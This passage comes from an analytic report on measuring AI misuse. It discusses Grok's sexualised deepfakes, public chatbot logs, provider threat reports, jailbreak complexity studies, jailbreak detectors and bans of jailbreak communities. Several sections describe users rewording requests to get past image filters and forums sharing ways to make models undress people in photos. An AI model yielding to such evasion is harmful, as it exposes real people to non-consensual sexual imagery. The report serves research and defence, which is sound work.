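The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the range from 2.94% to 3.05%, which isn't a margin of error. Before the manual review, the researchers tested the model on 200 conversations, half of them flagged. The results imply that it missed one case among the roughly 100 it had not flagged. In the full set, the model left 47,398 conversations unflagged. If it missed one in a hundred of those too, there were another 474 cases, and the rate was 4.0%. One miss is a weak basis for an estimate, but it shows how a detector that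 makes almost no errors on a balanced test can miss many cases when they are rare. The measured rate would also be too low if the pictures lost to deletion or moderation before the analysis were worse than average.

A more serious limit is that the study keeps only conversations in which Grok produced an image. This removes requests that Grok refused or ignored, so the study measures successful misuse rather than attempts. In the selection formula, each type's chance of entering the sample now includes its success rate. Suppose users send 1,000 requests to remove someone's clothes and 1,000 to put someone in a revealing costume, and Grok fulfils 50 of the nudity requests and 500 of the costume requests. Nudity then makes up half of the attempts but only 9% of the sample.

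Fontana and colleagues found that 54.1% of the confirmed cases involved changing to a sexualised outfit and 42.2% involved removing clothing or increasing nudity (a conversation could count as both). In January, X had restricted editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The sample therefore shows what still got through, and users may have asked for more explicit pictures far more often than these figures suggest.

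Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, content creators 25.1% and celebrities 23.9%. These figures are very uncertain, because the model that assigned the categories was right only 52% of the time in a test. Human annotators also struggled to tell a private person from a minor content creator. Fontana and colleagues regard 22.7% as a conservative estimate, since the model may have put some private individuals in other categories, but it may also have put other people in the private category.

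The public setting could lower the share too. Everyone can see who asked Grok for a picture, so a person who wants one of a colleague has good reason to use Grok's app or website instead. Nine users accounted for 309 of the 1,526 cases (about 20%), so a few people have a large influence on the results.

### Three million images in eleven days

The best-known figure about Grok comes from the weeks before those restrictions. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the images Grok posted on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to the total of about 4.6 million images gives an estimate of three million sexualised images.

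With a random sample of that size, the margin of error is under one percentage point. The definition of a sexualised image matters far more. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) explains that the Center counted any picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or a sexual position. The person in such a picture might have asked for it, or might not exist. SpaceDaily reports that the Center did not say how many of the estimated three million sexualised images were made without the consent of the people in them, so that number is unknown.

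Conger and colleagues examined 525,000 images from the first week of January for the New York Times, using two AI models and checking some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of a separate set of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing. Women made up 81% of those people, which implies that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing. The two teams got similar results for women with different methods, and much of the gap between 41% and 65% probably comes from whom and what the Center included.

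The Center's 65% and the later 3% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the restrictions eliminated 95% of the misuse. Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and got it, so many of the swimwear pictures in the Center's sample might not have qualified. The Center's January figure also covers an exceptional craze, in which Grok posted over 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. Misuse on X probably fell, because Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after the restrictions, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. But Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they can't say by how much.

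### Which differences are real

| Source | Period | What the researchers counted | Who counted as private or not a celebrity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes, Han and colleagues | Site as of late 2023 | The 1,942 people shown most often | People far below 100,000 to 200,000 followers | 14% |
| 4chan board, Cui and colleagues | January to March 2026 | 24,105 pictures and videos | People who were not public figures and had at most 10,000 followers | 55.8% |
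| 4chan board, Cui and colleagues | January to March 2026 | 16,876 requests | The same | 74.8% |
| Grok on X, Fontana and colleagues | February to March 2026 | 1,822 targets of fulfilled requests | People whom a model labelled as private | 22.7% |

The 4chan and Grok figures come from nearly the same weeks, so timing can't explain much of the difference between them. Definitions explain some of it. Cui and colleagues used only two categories, so a minor content creator with 5,000 followers would count as a non-celebrity on 4chan but could fall under "content creator" on X. Even so, public figures of some kind made up about 60% of the Grok targets, against 44% of the 4chan items and 25% of the 4chan requests. The targets probably do differ between the sites, because X is full of posts by and about public figures, while the 4chan board invites users to bring their own photographs, but the role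 labels are too unreliable to show how big the difference is.

The figures for gender are more reliable, since the model that Fontana and colleagues used labelled it correctly in 99.5% of test cases. About 81% of the Grok targets appeared to be women, compared with 95.3% of the people that Han and colleagues looked up on MrDeepFakes. Men were about four times as common among the Grok targets, who included Musk and several male political leaders, than on MrDeepFakes. Some users may have wanted to mock these men in public rather than make pornography, a motive that would seldom be seen on a site for sexual videos. But women were the large majority on both sites, and because the sites had different rules, tools and users, this finding is much more credible than one from a single site.

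### Mining a single site

A developer who had mined only MrDeepFakes might have built a filter that recognises famous faces and tested it on celebrities' names. The filter would have done well in that test but would not have protected most of the people in the 4chan requests. Adding more videos from the site or reweighting them would not have helped, because the site's rule kept out most private targets. Anyone who mines a site should first read its rules, including those that users set for their own threads, and should not infer anything from the absence of a category the rules ban.

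Recalculating the results without the most active accounts also helps. If leaving out the nine busiest Grok users or the ten busiest 4chan providers changes the share of private individuals a lot, that share reflects those people's behavior more than the site's.

Adding a second site helps only if the researcher knows how much misuse each site accounts for. The simple average of 55.8% on 4chan and 22.7% on Grok is 39%. If Grok produced ten times as many such pictures as 4chan, the combined share would be 26%. The difference in volume may be even larger at times. The 4chan board produced about 590 items a day, while Grok posted roughly 270,000 sexualised images a day during the January surge. Even if only one in a hundred of those was non-consensual, Grok produced more than four times as many as the board.

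The board is still important. The detection software that Cui and colleagues used attributed 42.4% of the board's fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family of image generators (which includes SDXL) and 66.5% of its videos to a model called Wan. Anyone can download these models and run them on a home computer, where no provider sees the request. Posts on such boards may be the only record of that misuse that researchers can find.

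## Conversation logs and providers' reports

A company that hosts a chatbot can record what people type into it, including the failed and embarrassing attempts at misuse that they rarely post on forums. If researchers could count how often each goal appears in these logs, they could work out how far a sample of community posts differs from what people actually attempt. Most logs are private, though, so outsiders rely on a few public collections and on what providers choose to publish.

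### Public logs from 2023

In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations from a website they ran from April to August 2023. Visitors could chat with 25 language models for free, one at a time or two side by side. They didn't have to register, but they had to accept terms that let the researchers publish what they typed. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses.

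The researchers ran every message through OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that scores text for several kinds of harmful content. It flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. Of these, 62% contained sexual content, 39% harassment, 17% violence, 7% hate and 2% self-harm (a conversation could fall into several categories).

*WildChat* (2024), which dates from the same period, gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations recorded. It checked the messages with OpenAI's tool and with Detoxify, another classifier for toxic text. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged.

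The 62% figure is a share of conversations and the 88.5% figure is a share of messages, so the gap between them doesn't show that WildChat's users were more interested in sex. If a log contains ten sexual role-plays with 20 flagged messages each, and 20 conversations with one flagged violent request each, sexual content makes up a third of the flagged conversations but 91% of the flagged messages.

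Neither group of users is typical. Someone planning a fraud has good reason to avoid a website that may publish the conversation, while a free site without registration may suit people who want a sexual story that isn't linked to their name. Many visitors to the first site also came to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which reanalyses the 777,453 English conversations, describes them as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. People therefore probably sent some of those prompts to see whether the model would refuse, as hobbyists do with the methamphetamine question.

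Even the ordinary topics differ between the two collections. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both, shows a distinct group of conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat, and one about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. When Zheng and colleagues sorted their own data by topic, they found two groups full of near-identical prompts that a script may have submitted in bulk, and they warned that the topics might not reflect real-world use.

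### What the classifier could see

OpenAI's tool sorted the flagged conversations into five categories, none of which was fraud, hacking or weapons. A polite request for an email that pretends to come from the recipient's bank isn't sexual, hateful or violent, so nothing in it should trigger a flag. These logs may contain thousands of such requests, but the published percentages wouldn't include them.

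The tool also missed content within its own categories. Zheng and colleagues collected 110 messages, most of them toxic, that one version of the tool had failed to flag. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the next version scored 0.36 on these messages, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. Because the researchers chose messages the tool had missed, the test doesn't show what share of all harmful messages it misses, but it does support their view that the true share of harmful conversations is above 5%.

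Other classifiers have a similar problem. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test set of real questions people had put to an open-source chatbot. Detectors trained on existing toxicity datasets, which come mostly from social media, did poorly on it. This fits the earlier finding that people who wanted disturbing pictures hardly ever used toxic language.

### One website, very different models

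For seven of the models, Zheng and colleagues also counted the conversations in which the tool flagged something the user had written. This count is closer to the number of misuse attempts than the 5.4% figure, which includes conversations in which only the chatbot's answer was harmful.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | Share | Sexual content among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
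| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% | 81% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% | 62% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% | 93% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% | 71% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% | 67% |

Vicuna-33B had 5% of these conversations but a quarter of the flagged attempts. The 2026 reanalysis points out that the same classifier labelled every model's messages, so the detector can't be the reason. Perhaps users heard that this model would write sexual stories, or perhaps a few people used it very heavily. In either case, a log from one model can be a poor guide to how people try to misuse another model on the same website, let alone another company's service.

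The last column shows how looking only at successful attempts can mislead researchers. Only a third of the conversations in which Llama-2 gave a flagged answer involved sexual content, compared with 93% for Vicuna-33B. Llama-2's developers had trained it to refuse, and it gave a flagged answer in only 53 conversations. Its users may have asked for sexual content as often as other models' users did but not received it.

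### How Clio groups private conversations

A provider has far more conversations than any public collection, but its users haven't agreed to let strangers read them. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its chatbot Claude without having staff read the conversations one by one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, describes how Clio works.

Suppose a customer tells the bookshop's chatbot that she is Anna from Leeds and wants to know how a detective novel ends before her book club meets.

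1. A language model reads the conversation and writes a short description of the request, leaving out personal details: "The user wants to know the ending of a novel."
2. Software groups this description with similar ones from other conversations.
3. The system drops groups with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users, since a small group could identify someone. A summary describes each group that remains, such as "requests for the endings of novels".
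4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains details such as names and 5 that it contains only general information.
5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that staff can start with broad subjects and move to narrower ones.

The bookshop's owner might learn that 300 of 10,000 conversations were attempts to get an ending, without seeing Anna's name. The groups' major advantage over the five categories in the public logs is that they come from the conversations themselves, so a common type of fraud could show up even if nobody had thought to make a category for it.

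The method is much weaker at detecting rare misuse. In a sample of a million conversations, a threshold of 50 conversations hides anything that makes up less than 0.005% of the total. Requests for help with weapons could easily fall below that. The minimum number of users could also hide a scam gang that sends thousands of requests from three accounts.

Disguised requests can also be misclassified. The customer who asked for a play about a librarian wanted the same ending, but a model that describes her request may well classify it as creative writing. It would probably group a romance scammer's request for a warm reply with ordinary messages.

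*Clio* (2024) names two remaining privacy risks. Personal details could get through several stages if the safeguards fail in the same way, and a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any individual. Its developers consider this unlikely and audit the system regularly.

### The cases providers publish

Providers also investigate individual users and describe some of them in threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It lists seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). One case concerns Russian espionage against more than 20 organisations, and another concerns a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic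 warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has case studies of two scams, four covert influence campaigns and one operation that targeted people online, as well as a section on romance scams. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two campaigns. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a Cambodian group, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. Eight of these 12 operations were attempts to influence public opinion, but OpenAI chose which operations to write about, so the proportion is not a reliable estimate of how much of ChatGPT's misuse is propaganda.

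How investigators find cases also affects which cases get reported. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian group after a lead from WhatsApp. A scam run on a large messaging service therefore has an extra chance of being discovered, unlike misuse by someone using a chatbot alone at home.

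Investigators can, however, learn the purpose of requests that look innocent. The people behind one of the Chinese campaigns asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove links and format data for spreadsheets. They also had it edit their work reports, which described how they planned to build convincing accounts and avoid detection. OpenAI could tell from those reports what the spreadsheets were for. A group that kept its plans out of the chatbot would have been harder to recognise, so published cases probably overrepresent careless offenders.

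The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on activity in Google's own Gemini models, the group's research, and the work of Mandiant, Google's security firm, which organisations call in after an attack. Mandiant's work can reveal misuse of other companies' models. In one case, the group found attack code that exploited a previously unknown flaw, and was confident that the attackers had used AI, though probably not Gemini. The evidence included textbook-style explanations in the code and an invented severity score. If the attackers had removed such traces, the group might not have noticed their use of AI.

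Google has since published two more editions. According to CyberInsider, the September edition describes a criminal who used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. The November edition also covers Gemini and other companies' tools, and according to its title, attacks by AI agents have crossed "a significant threshold". These reports are good evidence of what some attackers can now do, but not of how common such attacks are.

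The May edition's one statement about frequency is that attackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting. Google gives no percentage, but the statement agrees with the Cambridge researchers' finding that forum members mostly used AI for ordinary programming, even though the two teams observed very different people. If both are right, any filter that judges one message at a time would let through much of what criminals ask for.

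### Accounts without a total

OpenAI's June report doesn't give a denominator, such as the number of accounts or conversations the company examined, so readers can't calculate a rate from it. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), says the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. This is about two a month, but it reflects OpenAI's investigations and publications more than the amount of misuse.

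Anthropic has come closer to measuring how common each type of misuse is by analysing 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or investigators had identified the accounts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, the most common use.

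This is compatible with the finding that criminals mostly ask for ordinary help, because Anthropic bans people for breaking its rules, and fixing a bug in a website doesn't break them. An account that a criminal used only for ordinary work would probably not be among the 832. Malware may also be easier to recognise than other kinds of cyber misuse, which would raise its share further.

Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. Google's May report describes attackers who register accounts automatically and switch between them to exploit free trials, so one person could receive dozens of bans. Conversely, Anthropic's September report describes a criminal who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A simple count by customer would attribute those requests to the victim.

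The number of requests can be just as misleading. Google saw the North Korean hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. Each prompt is a misuse attempt by the definition used here, so a provider that reported only the total could make one group's activity look like a widespread trend.

A provider also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a probably Russian operation that had ChatGPT write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI would then have a log of the request for the prompts but not of the request for the videos.

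Some misuse may not appear in any provider's logs. In its June report, OpenAI says that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models that people can download and run themselves. OpenAI doesn't know why these two campaigns used ChatGPT instead. If a campaign followed the strategy, outsiders could find only its results.

### Incidents in the public record

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) classified misuse tactics using about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it ends before AI agents were in common use. Its method has an advantage over conversation logs because it can include incidents involving any model, even one that ran offline.

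But somebody has to notice an incident and find it worth reporting. Two hundred incidents in 15 months is about 13 a month. During five months of the same period, the tool flagged more than 54,000 conversations on a single website. Most of those conversations would never make the news, because a refused request or a private sexual story has no victim who might complain and gives a journalist little to write about. A fake video of a politician is much more likely to be reported than a thousand slightly better scam emails, whose recipients may not know that AI was involved.

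### Do logs and communities show the same goals?

| Source | Unit | Leading goal | What the source leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 54,427 flagged conversations | Sexual content, 62% | Goals outside the classifier's categories, such as fraud |
| WildChat | Flagged user messages | Sexual content, 88.5% | The same |
| Anthropic's banned accounts | 832 accounts | Attack tools, 67.3% | Everything except cyber misuse |
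| OpenAI's 2026 reports | 12 operations | Covert influence, 8 of 12 | Cases OpenAI didn't find or didn't publish |
| 4chan board, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro | 1,000 opening posts | Non-consensual sexual imagery, 86.1% | Goals that members pursue elsewhere |
| Cybercrime forums, Hughes and colleagues | Threads, without a count by goal | Coding, spam and romance scams | Private and invitation-only groups |

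In every row, the most common goal is one that was likely to appear in that source. The board exists for sexual pictures, the banned accounts had all broken rules on cyber misuse, and the classifier was meant to detect sexual content. The large collections of jailbreak prompts can't show which goal is most common overall either, because researchers took the goals for their tests from a company's policy.

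The logs still allow a rough check. Sexual content appeared in about 34,000 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so fraud or hacking would have to appear in more than one conversation in 29 to be more common. That seems unlikely on a website where people came to compare chatbots, so sexual content was probably the most common goal of misuse there in 2023, even allowing for everything the classifier missed.

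Sexual fiction is missing from Anthropic's seven areas and from the titles of OpenAI's cases. A developer who based a test set on threat reports would prepare for espionage, fraud and propaganda, and might never test the kind of request that users send most often. A developer who relied on the public logs would make the opposite mistake. The threat reports may still be the better guide to serious harm, because one espionage campaign can do more damage than thousands of sexual stories about invented characters. But neither source shows how common each kind of misuse attempt is.

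### What a provider could release

A provider could do a proper check without publishing any conversations. It could draw a random sample of a million conversations from one month, sort them by goal, and publish the number in each category. The counts should include direct requests as well as jailbreaks, and refused requests as well as successful ones. For each goal, the provider should give the number of accounts and the share of requests that came from the busiest accounts. If privacy rules forbid exact figures for small categories, reporting "fewer than 50" would be more useful than leaving the category out, because readers would know that the provider had looked.

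The provider would also need to say how often its classifier is wrong, which means checking conversations that it did not flag. If the classifier flags 50,000 of the million, and reviewers read 1,000 of the other 950,000 and find no misuse, misuse could still make up as much as 0.3% of the unflagged conversations, or about 2,850. That many missed conversations would hardly matter for sexual content, but they could include every request about weapons in the sample. Reviewers would have to check far more conversations, probably with the help of a second model, before they could say much about rare goals.

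Finally, the provider should publish its definitions and, if possible, its classifier, so that researchers can sort forum posts about the same service from the same month by the same method and measure the selection bias directly. In the invented example from earlier, sexual content made up 94% of the posts but 70% of the attempts, while fraud made up 3.4% of the posts and 25% of the attempts. Dividing the share of posts by the share of attempts gives 1.34 for sexual content and 0.136 for fraud, so people were about ten times as likely to post an attempt at sexual content as an attempt at fraud.

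The ratio would be most useful where no logs exist, as with models that people run at home. Researchers could apply the same correction to posts about those models, but they would have to assume that the people running them post in much the same way as users of the logged service. That assumption may be wrong, because people whom no company can ban have less reason to be discreet. Even so, a ratio measured on one service would be a better starting point than a guess.

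Zheng and colleagues say that commercial providers often withhold their logs because of competition. However, a rival would learn very little from a table of shares. The classifier's error rates are more sensitive, because fraudsters could learn from them which kinds of fraud it misses. A provider could publish the shares with a margin of error and give the detailed error rates only to outside auditors.

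## How communities and evasion tactics change over time

Measurements of misuse go out of date as providers block jailbreaks, users write new ones, and the sites where people share them close or move. How long a collection of jailbreaks stays useful depends on what a researcher wants from it, because the wording can change within days while the basic tactics seem to last much longer.

### Are jailbreaks getting more complex?

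Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) argue in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* that jailbreaks don't become more elaborate as safeguards improve. They combined 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. Nearly 90% of the conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The rest came from a website where people shared their ChatGPT conversations, the OpenAssistant project, and two red-teaming contests at the hacking conference DEF CON.

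The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and as a successful one if the model's side did too. This gave 110,229 attempts, including 36,288 successes. They treated the other 2.1 million conversations as normal. They then analysed a sample of 103,981 conversations using 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how compressible the text was.

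To compare the groups, they used Cliff's delta. Pick one jailbreak and one normal conversation at random. For length, delta is the chance that the jailbreak is longer minus the chance that it is shorter:

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

For example, three jailbreaks of 10, 40 and 50 words and three normal messages of 20, 30 and 45 words make nine pairs. The jailbreak is longer in five pairs and shorter in four, so δ = 5/9 − 4/9 = 0.11. A δ of 0 means neither group tends to be longer, and a δ of 1 means every jailbreak is longer than every normal message.

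Creo and colleagues made 36 comparisons, and the average delta was 0.016. In a single comparison without ties, that would mean one group scored higher in 50.8% of pairs. Positive and negative differences partly cancel out in this average. For example, successful jailbreaks were longer than normal conversations (0.20) but had a less varied vocabulary (−0.18). Ignoring direction, a typical difference was about 0.09, still below the 0.15 threshold under which the researchers regard a difference as negligible.

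Only WildChat had enough dated conversations to show change over time. Its users' messages hardly changed in complexity (average delta −0.025). The models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 (−0.217) and mostly stayed that way, which the researchers attribute to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that there is no endless arms race and that jailbreaks written by ordinary users have reached a ceiling, perhaps because of the limits of human language and thought.

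### Problems with the ceiling

The conclusion depends on treating toxic language as a sign of jailbreaking. Like the classifiers used on the public logs, this rule misses politely worded misuse, and it counts a user who swears at the chatbot over a wrong answer as a jailbreaker. The study therefore probably classed many elaborate jailbreaks as normal, since they often look innocent. It shows that toxic messages are about as complex as other messages, not that jailbreaks are. The jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, which Shen and colleagues didn't select for toxicity, were one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts.

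The 12 measures also describe text rather than ingenuity, so a short, clever trick would score as simple. None of the measures followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are fairly common, but this doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. The two alternatives that the researchers tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either, though extreme values are rarer in them.

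The evidence of stability over time is thin too. WildChat's users had agreed to let researchers record them, so their conversations can't show what members of a jailbreak group were doing. Toxicity in WildChat changed by −0.04 on average, but the standard deviation was 0.18, so at least one of the comparisons behind that average must have exceeded the 0.15 threshold. The largest differences between datasets were between the two DEF CON contests, held a year apart with similar participants. When conversations from the two contests were paired, those from one contest were longer nearly three quarters of the time. The contests may have set different tasks, but these differences don't suggest stability.

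The fall in the models' toxicity is easier to believe than the ceiling, because it was sudden and coincided with known updates. The ceiling may only reflect who was in the data and when. By mid-2026, Hughes and colleagues were seeing more elaborate jailbreaks on cybercrime forums.

### Detectors trained on old jailbreaks

Training a detector on old jailbreaks and testing it on new ones shows more directly how fast jailbreaks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* did this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, it missed 4.2% when set to wrongly flag one harmless prompt in a thousand.

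Regular retraining almost solved the problem. Detectors retrained weekly or monthly missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks in the last month. Nobody had to label the new prompts, because each detector was trained on labels it had generated itself. This works only if new jailbreaks are similar enough to old ones for the detector to recognise them. It also requires enough human-labelled data at the start. When people had labelled only the first week of data, monthly retraining was hardly better than none (4.4% missed against 4.5%, at a slightly looser setting).

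These error rates come partly from a simulation. The researchers had no log of which jailbreaks people used each day, so they drew 3,000 of the 3,900 from 76 templates on JailbreakChat. They assumed that half of users pick a template by its total votes and half by how fast it is gaining votes. Under the first rule, old favourites keep appearing long after most people may have stopped using them, so real jailbreaks could have changed faster than the simulated ones. The researchers also left out 1,036 prompts from the website FlowGPT, mostly long stories meant to produce explicit content, because nobody could reuse them for other requests, so the results don't measure how quickly prompts of that sort change.

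Even so, the detector caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month. Most of the new templates must have resembled the old ones. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, found something similar when they removed one family of tactics at a time from the training data and tested the detector on that family. It missed 4% of role-play jailbreaks, between 0% and 4% in three families that claim special privileges, and 8% of those that appeal to the model's ethics. The test was easier than it sounds because software had assigned most of the family labels with just over 80% accuracy, so some role-play prompts had probably stayed in the training data under another label.

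Retraining a detector on a community's posts prepares it for what that community will probably write next, but not for methods that its members don't use. *JailbreaksOverTime* also tested its regularly retrained detector on jailbreaks generated by two automated methods that were not in its training data. Of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers, the detector caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other. A second system, which tried each suspected jailbreak on a model with ten known harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

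### Updating in hours

Some companies now update their filters much faster than once a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor that looks for failures in live traffic, generates training data about them and retrains the company's filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months from April 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over.

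Fifteen threats in two months is about twice the rate that Sangfor's staff could handle before, which was three or four a month. A team that can deal with more threats has more reason to record them, so the increase doesn't show that attackers had sped up. Some of the threats were also new only to the filter. One was requests for help with gambling, which people may have been making for years. Gaps like this in the filter typically come to light when a customer such as a bank complains.

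A developer could use an alarm for unfamiliar attacks to decide when to collect data again. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that checks whether any known attack method could explain a stream of attack prompts. The main version, which considers only the latest prompts, detected 46% of unseen methods, and a version that uses the whole history detected 65%. At those rates, a developer would still need to collect data on a schedule as well.

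### When a large site closes

The places where people share AI misuse can change more abruptly than the tactics. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later the deepfake site MrDeepFakes shut down, saying that a service provider had cut it off. A researcher who tracked only that site would have seen non-consensual sexual imagery fall to zero, even if people were still sharing it elsewhere.

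Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three other sites, two of which they don't name. For each section devoted to AI fakes, they built a forecast from the site's other pornographic sections, weighted so that together they matched the AI section before the vote. They compared this forecast with what people posted in the 23 weeks after the vote.

| Section | Posts per week compared with the forecast | New contributors per week compared with the forecast |
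|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI fakes | +737 | +111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 (no clear difference) | No reliable forecast |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 (no clear difference) | No reliable forecast |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

The increase on 4chan is large for a board that averaged about 10,300 posts a week over the whole study. But 4chan was compared with only nine other boards, so even the strongest possible result would occur by chance one time in ten. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days shortly before the vote.

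The evidence is too weak to support Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's claim that the law and the closure caused the increases on 4chan. Better image generators would also have raised activity in the AI sections alone, and the forecast can't separate the two explanations. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act and well before the American vote. The study does show convincingly that activity on these sites didn't fall. Some users of MrDeepFakes probably moved to them, though the researchers didn't follow individual users between sites.

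Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February 2018, as DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) reported. MrDeepFakes launched about a week later.

The closure of a site can also change the apparent mix of misuse. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 requests a week from a celebrity site, where 14% of the targets are private individuals, and 1,000 from a board where 75% are. The combined share of private individuals is 44.5%. If the celebrity site closes, that share rises to 75%, even if people on the board keep making the same requests.

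### Bans and moves to private spaces

Platforms also ban jailbreak groups. In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 users according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Reddit's notice cited a rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. The Star (2025), citing a WIRED report, describes what seems to be the same ban and quotes a spokesperson on Reddit's rules against non-consensual intimate media. Members had been sharing ways to make Google's Gemini undress women in photographs. Former members began gathering on Discord servers, and some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms.

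Researchers could not repeat the JailbreakHub study with the same sources today, because the banned forum was its main source on Reddit. A new collection would probably contain fewer Reddit posts, possibly because of the ban rather than any loss of interest. Discord groups are also harder to find, so the collection might be smaller even if people were jailbreaking more.

X changed its terms from 15 January 2026 to forbid jailbreaking, which may discourage people from posting their methods there under their own names.

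The move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, has a similar effect. Some versions need no jailbreak, so as more people switch, posts about jailbreaks may be replaced by questions about choosing and installing a model. A researcher who searched only for jailbreaks would see a decline and might attribute it to the safeguards.

### Grok users change their wording

Users can also stay on the same site and change what they type. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. However, Grok's own app and website could still make far more explicit pictures, which a collection from X alone would have missed.

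In an audit summarised by Fontana and colleagues, Lefkowitz (2026) examined 43 incidents in which people used Grok to sexualise a particular person. Users had substituted other words for terms that safeguards might catch. These incidents show that this happens, but not how often. Lefkowitz also argued that limiting image generation to paying users made money from the feature without addressing the risk.

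Many Grok users don't seem to have needed much ingenuity. According to the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d*, more than half of the requests it collected contained similar or repeated wording, which a filter could easily catch. The Centre expects users to try to get round such filters over time. This fits a later WIRED report, relayed in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The filters appeared to have reduced sexualised pictures of real people, while users often relied on indirect descriptions to get graphic content.

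Changes like these quickly make a list of search terms obsolete. The best-known requests in the January craze were for bikinis, but swimwear of any kind featured in only 5.2% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed in February and March. (Their sample leaves out any swimwear requests that Grok refused, and there may have been many.) The share of misuse also varied by day. It was usually in the low single digits but once rose slightly above 6%, twice the average, so a researcher who collected data only on that day would have badly overestimated the problem.

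### New wording, old tactics

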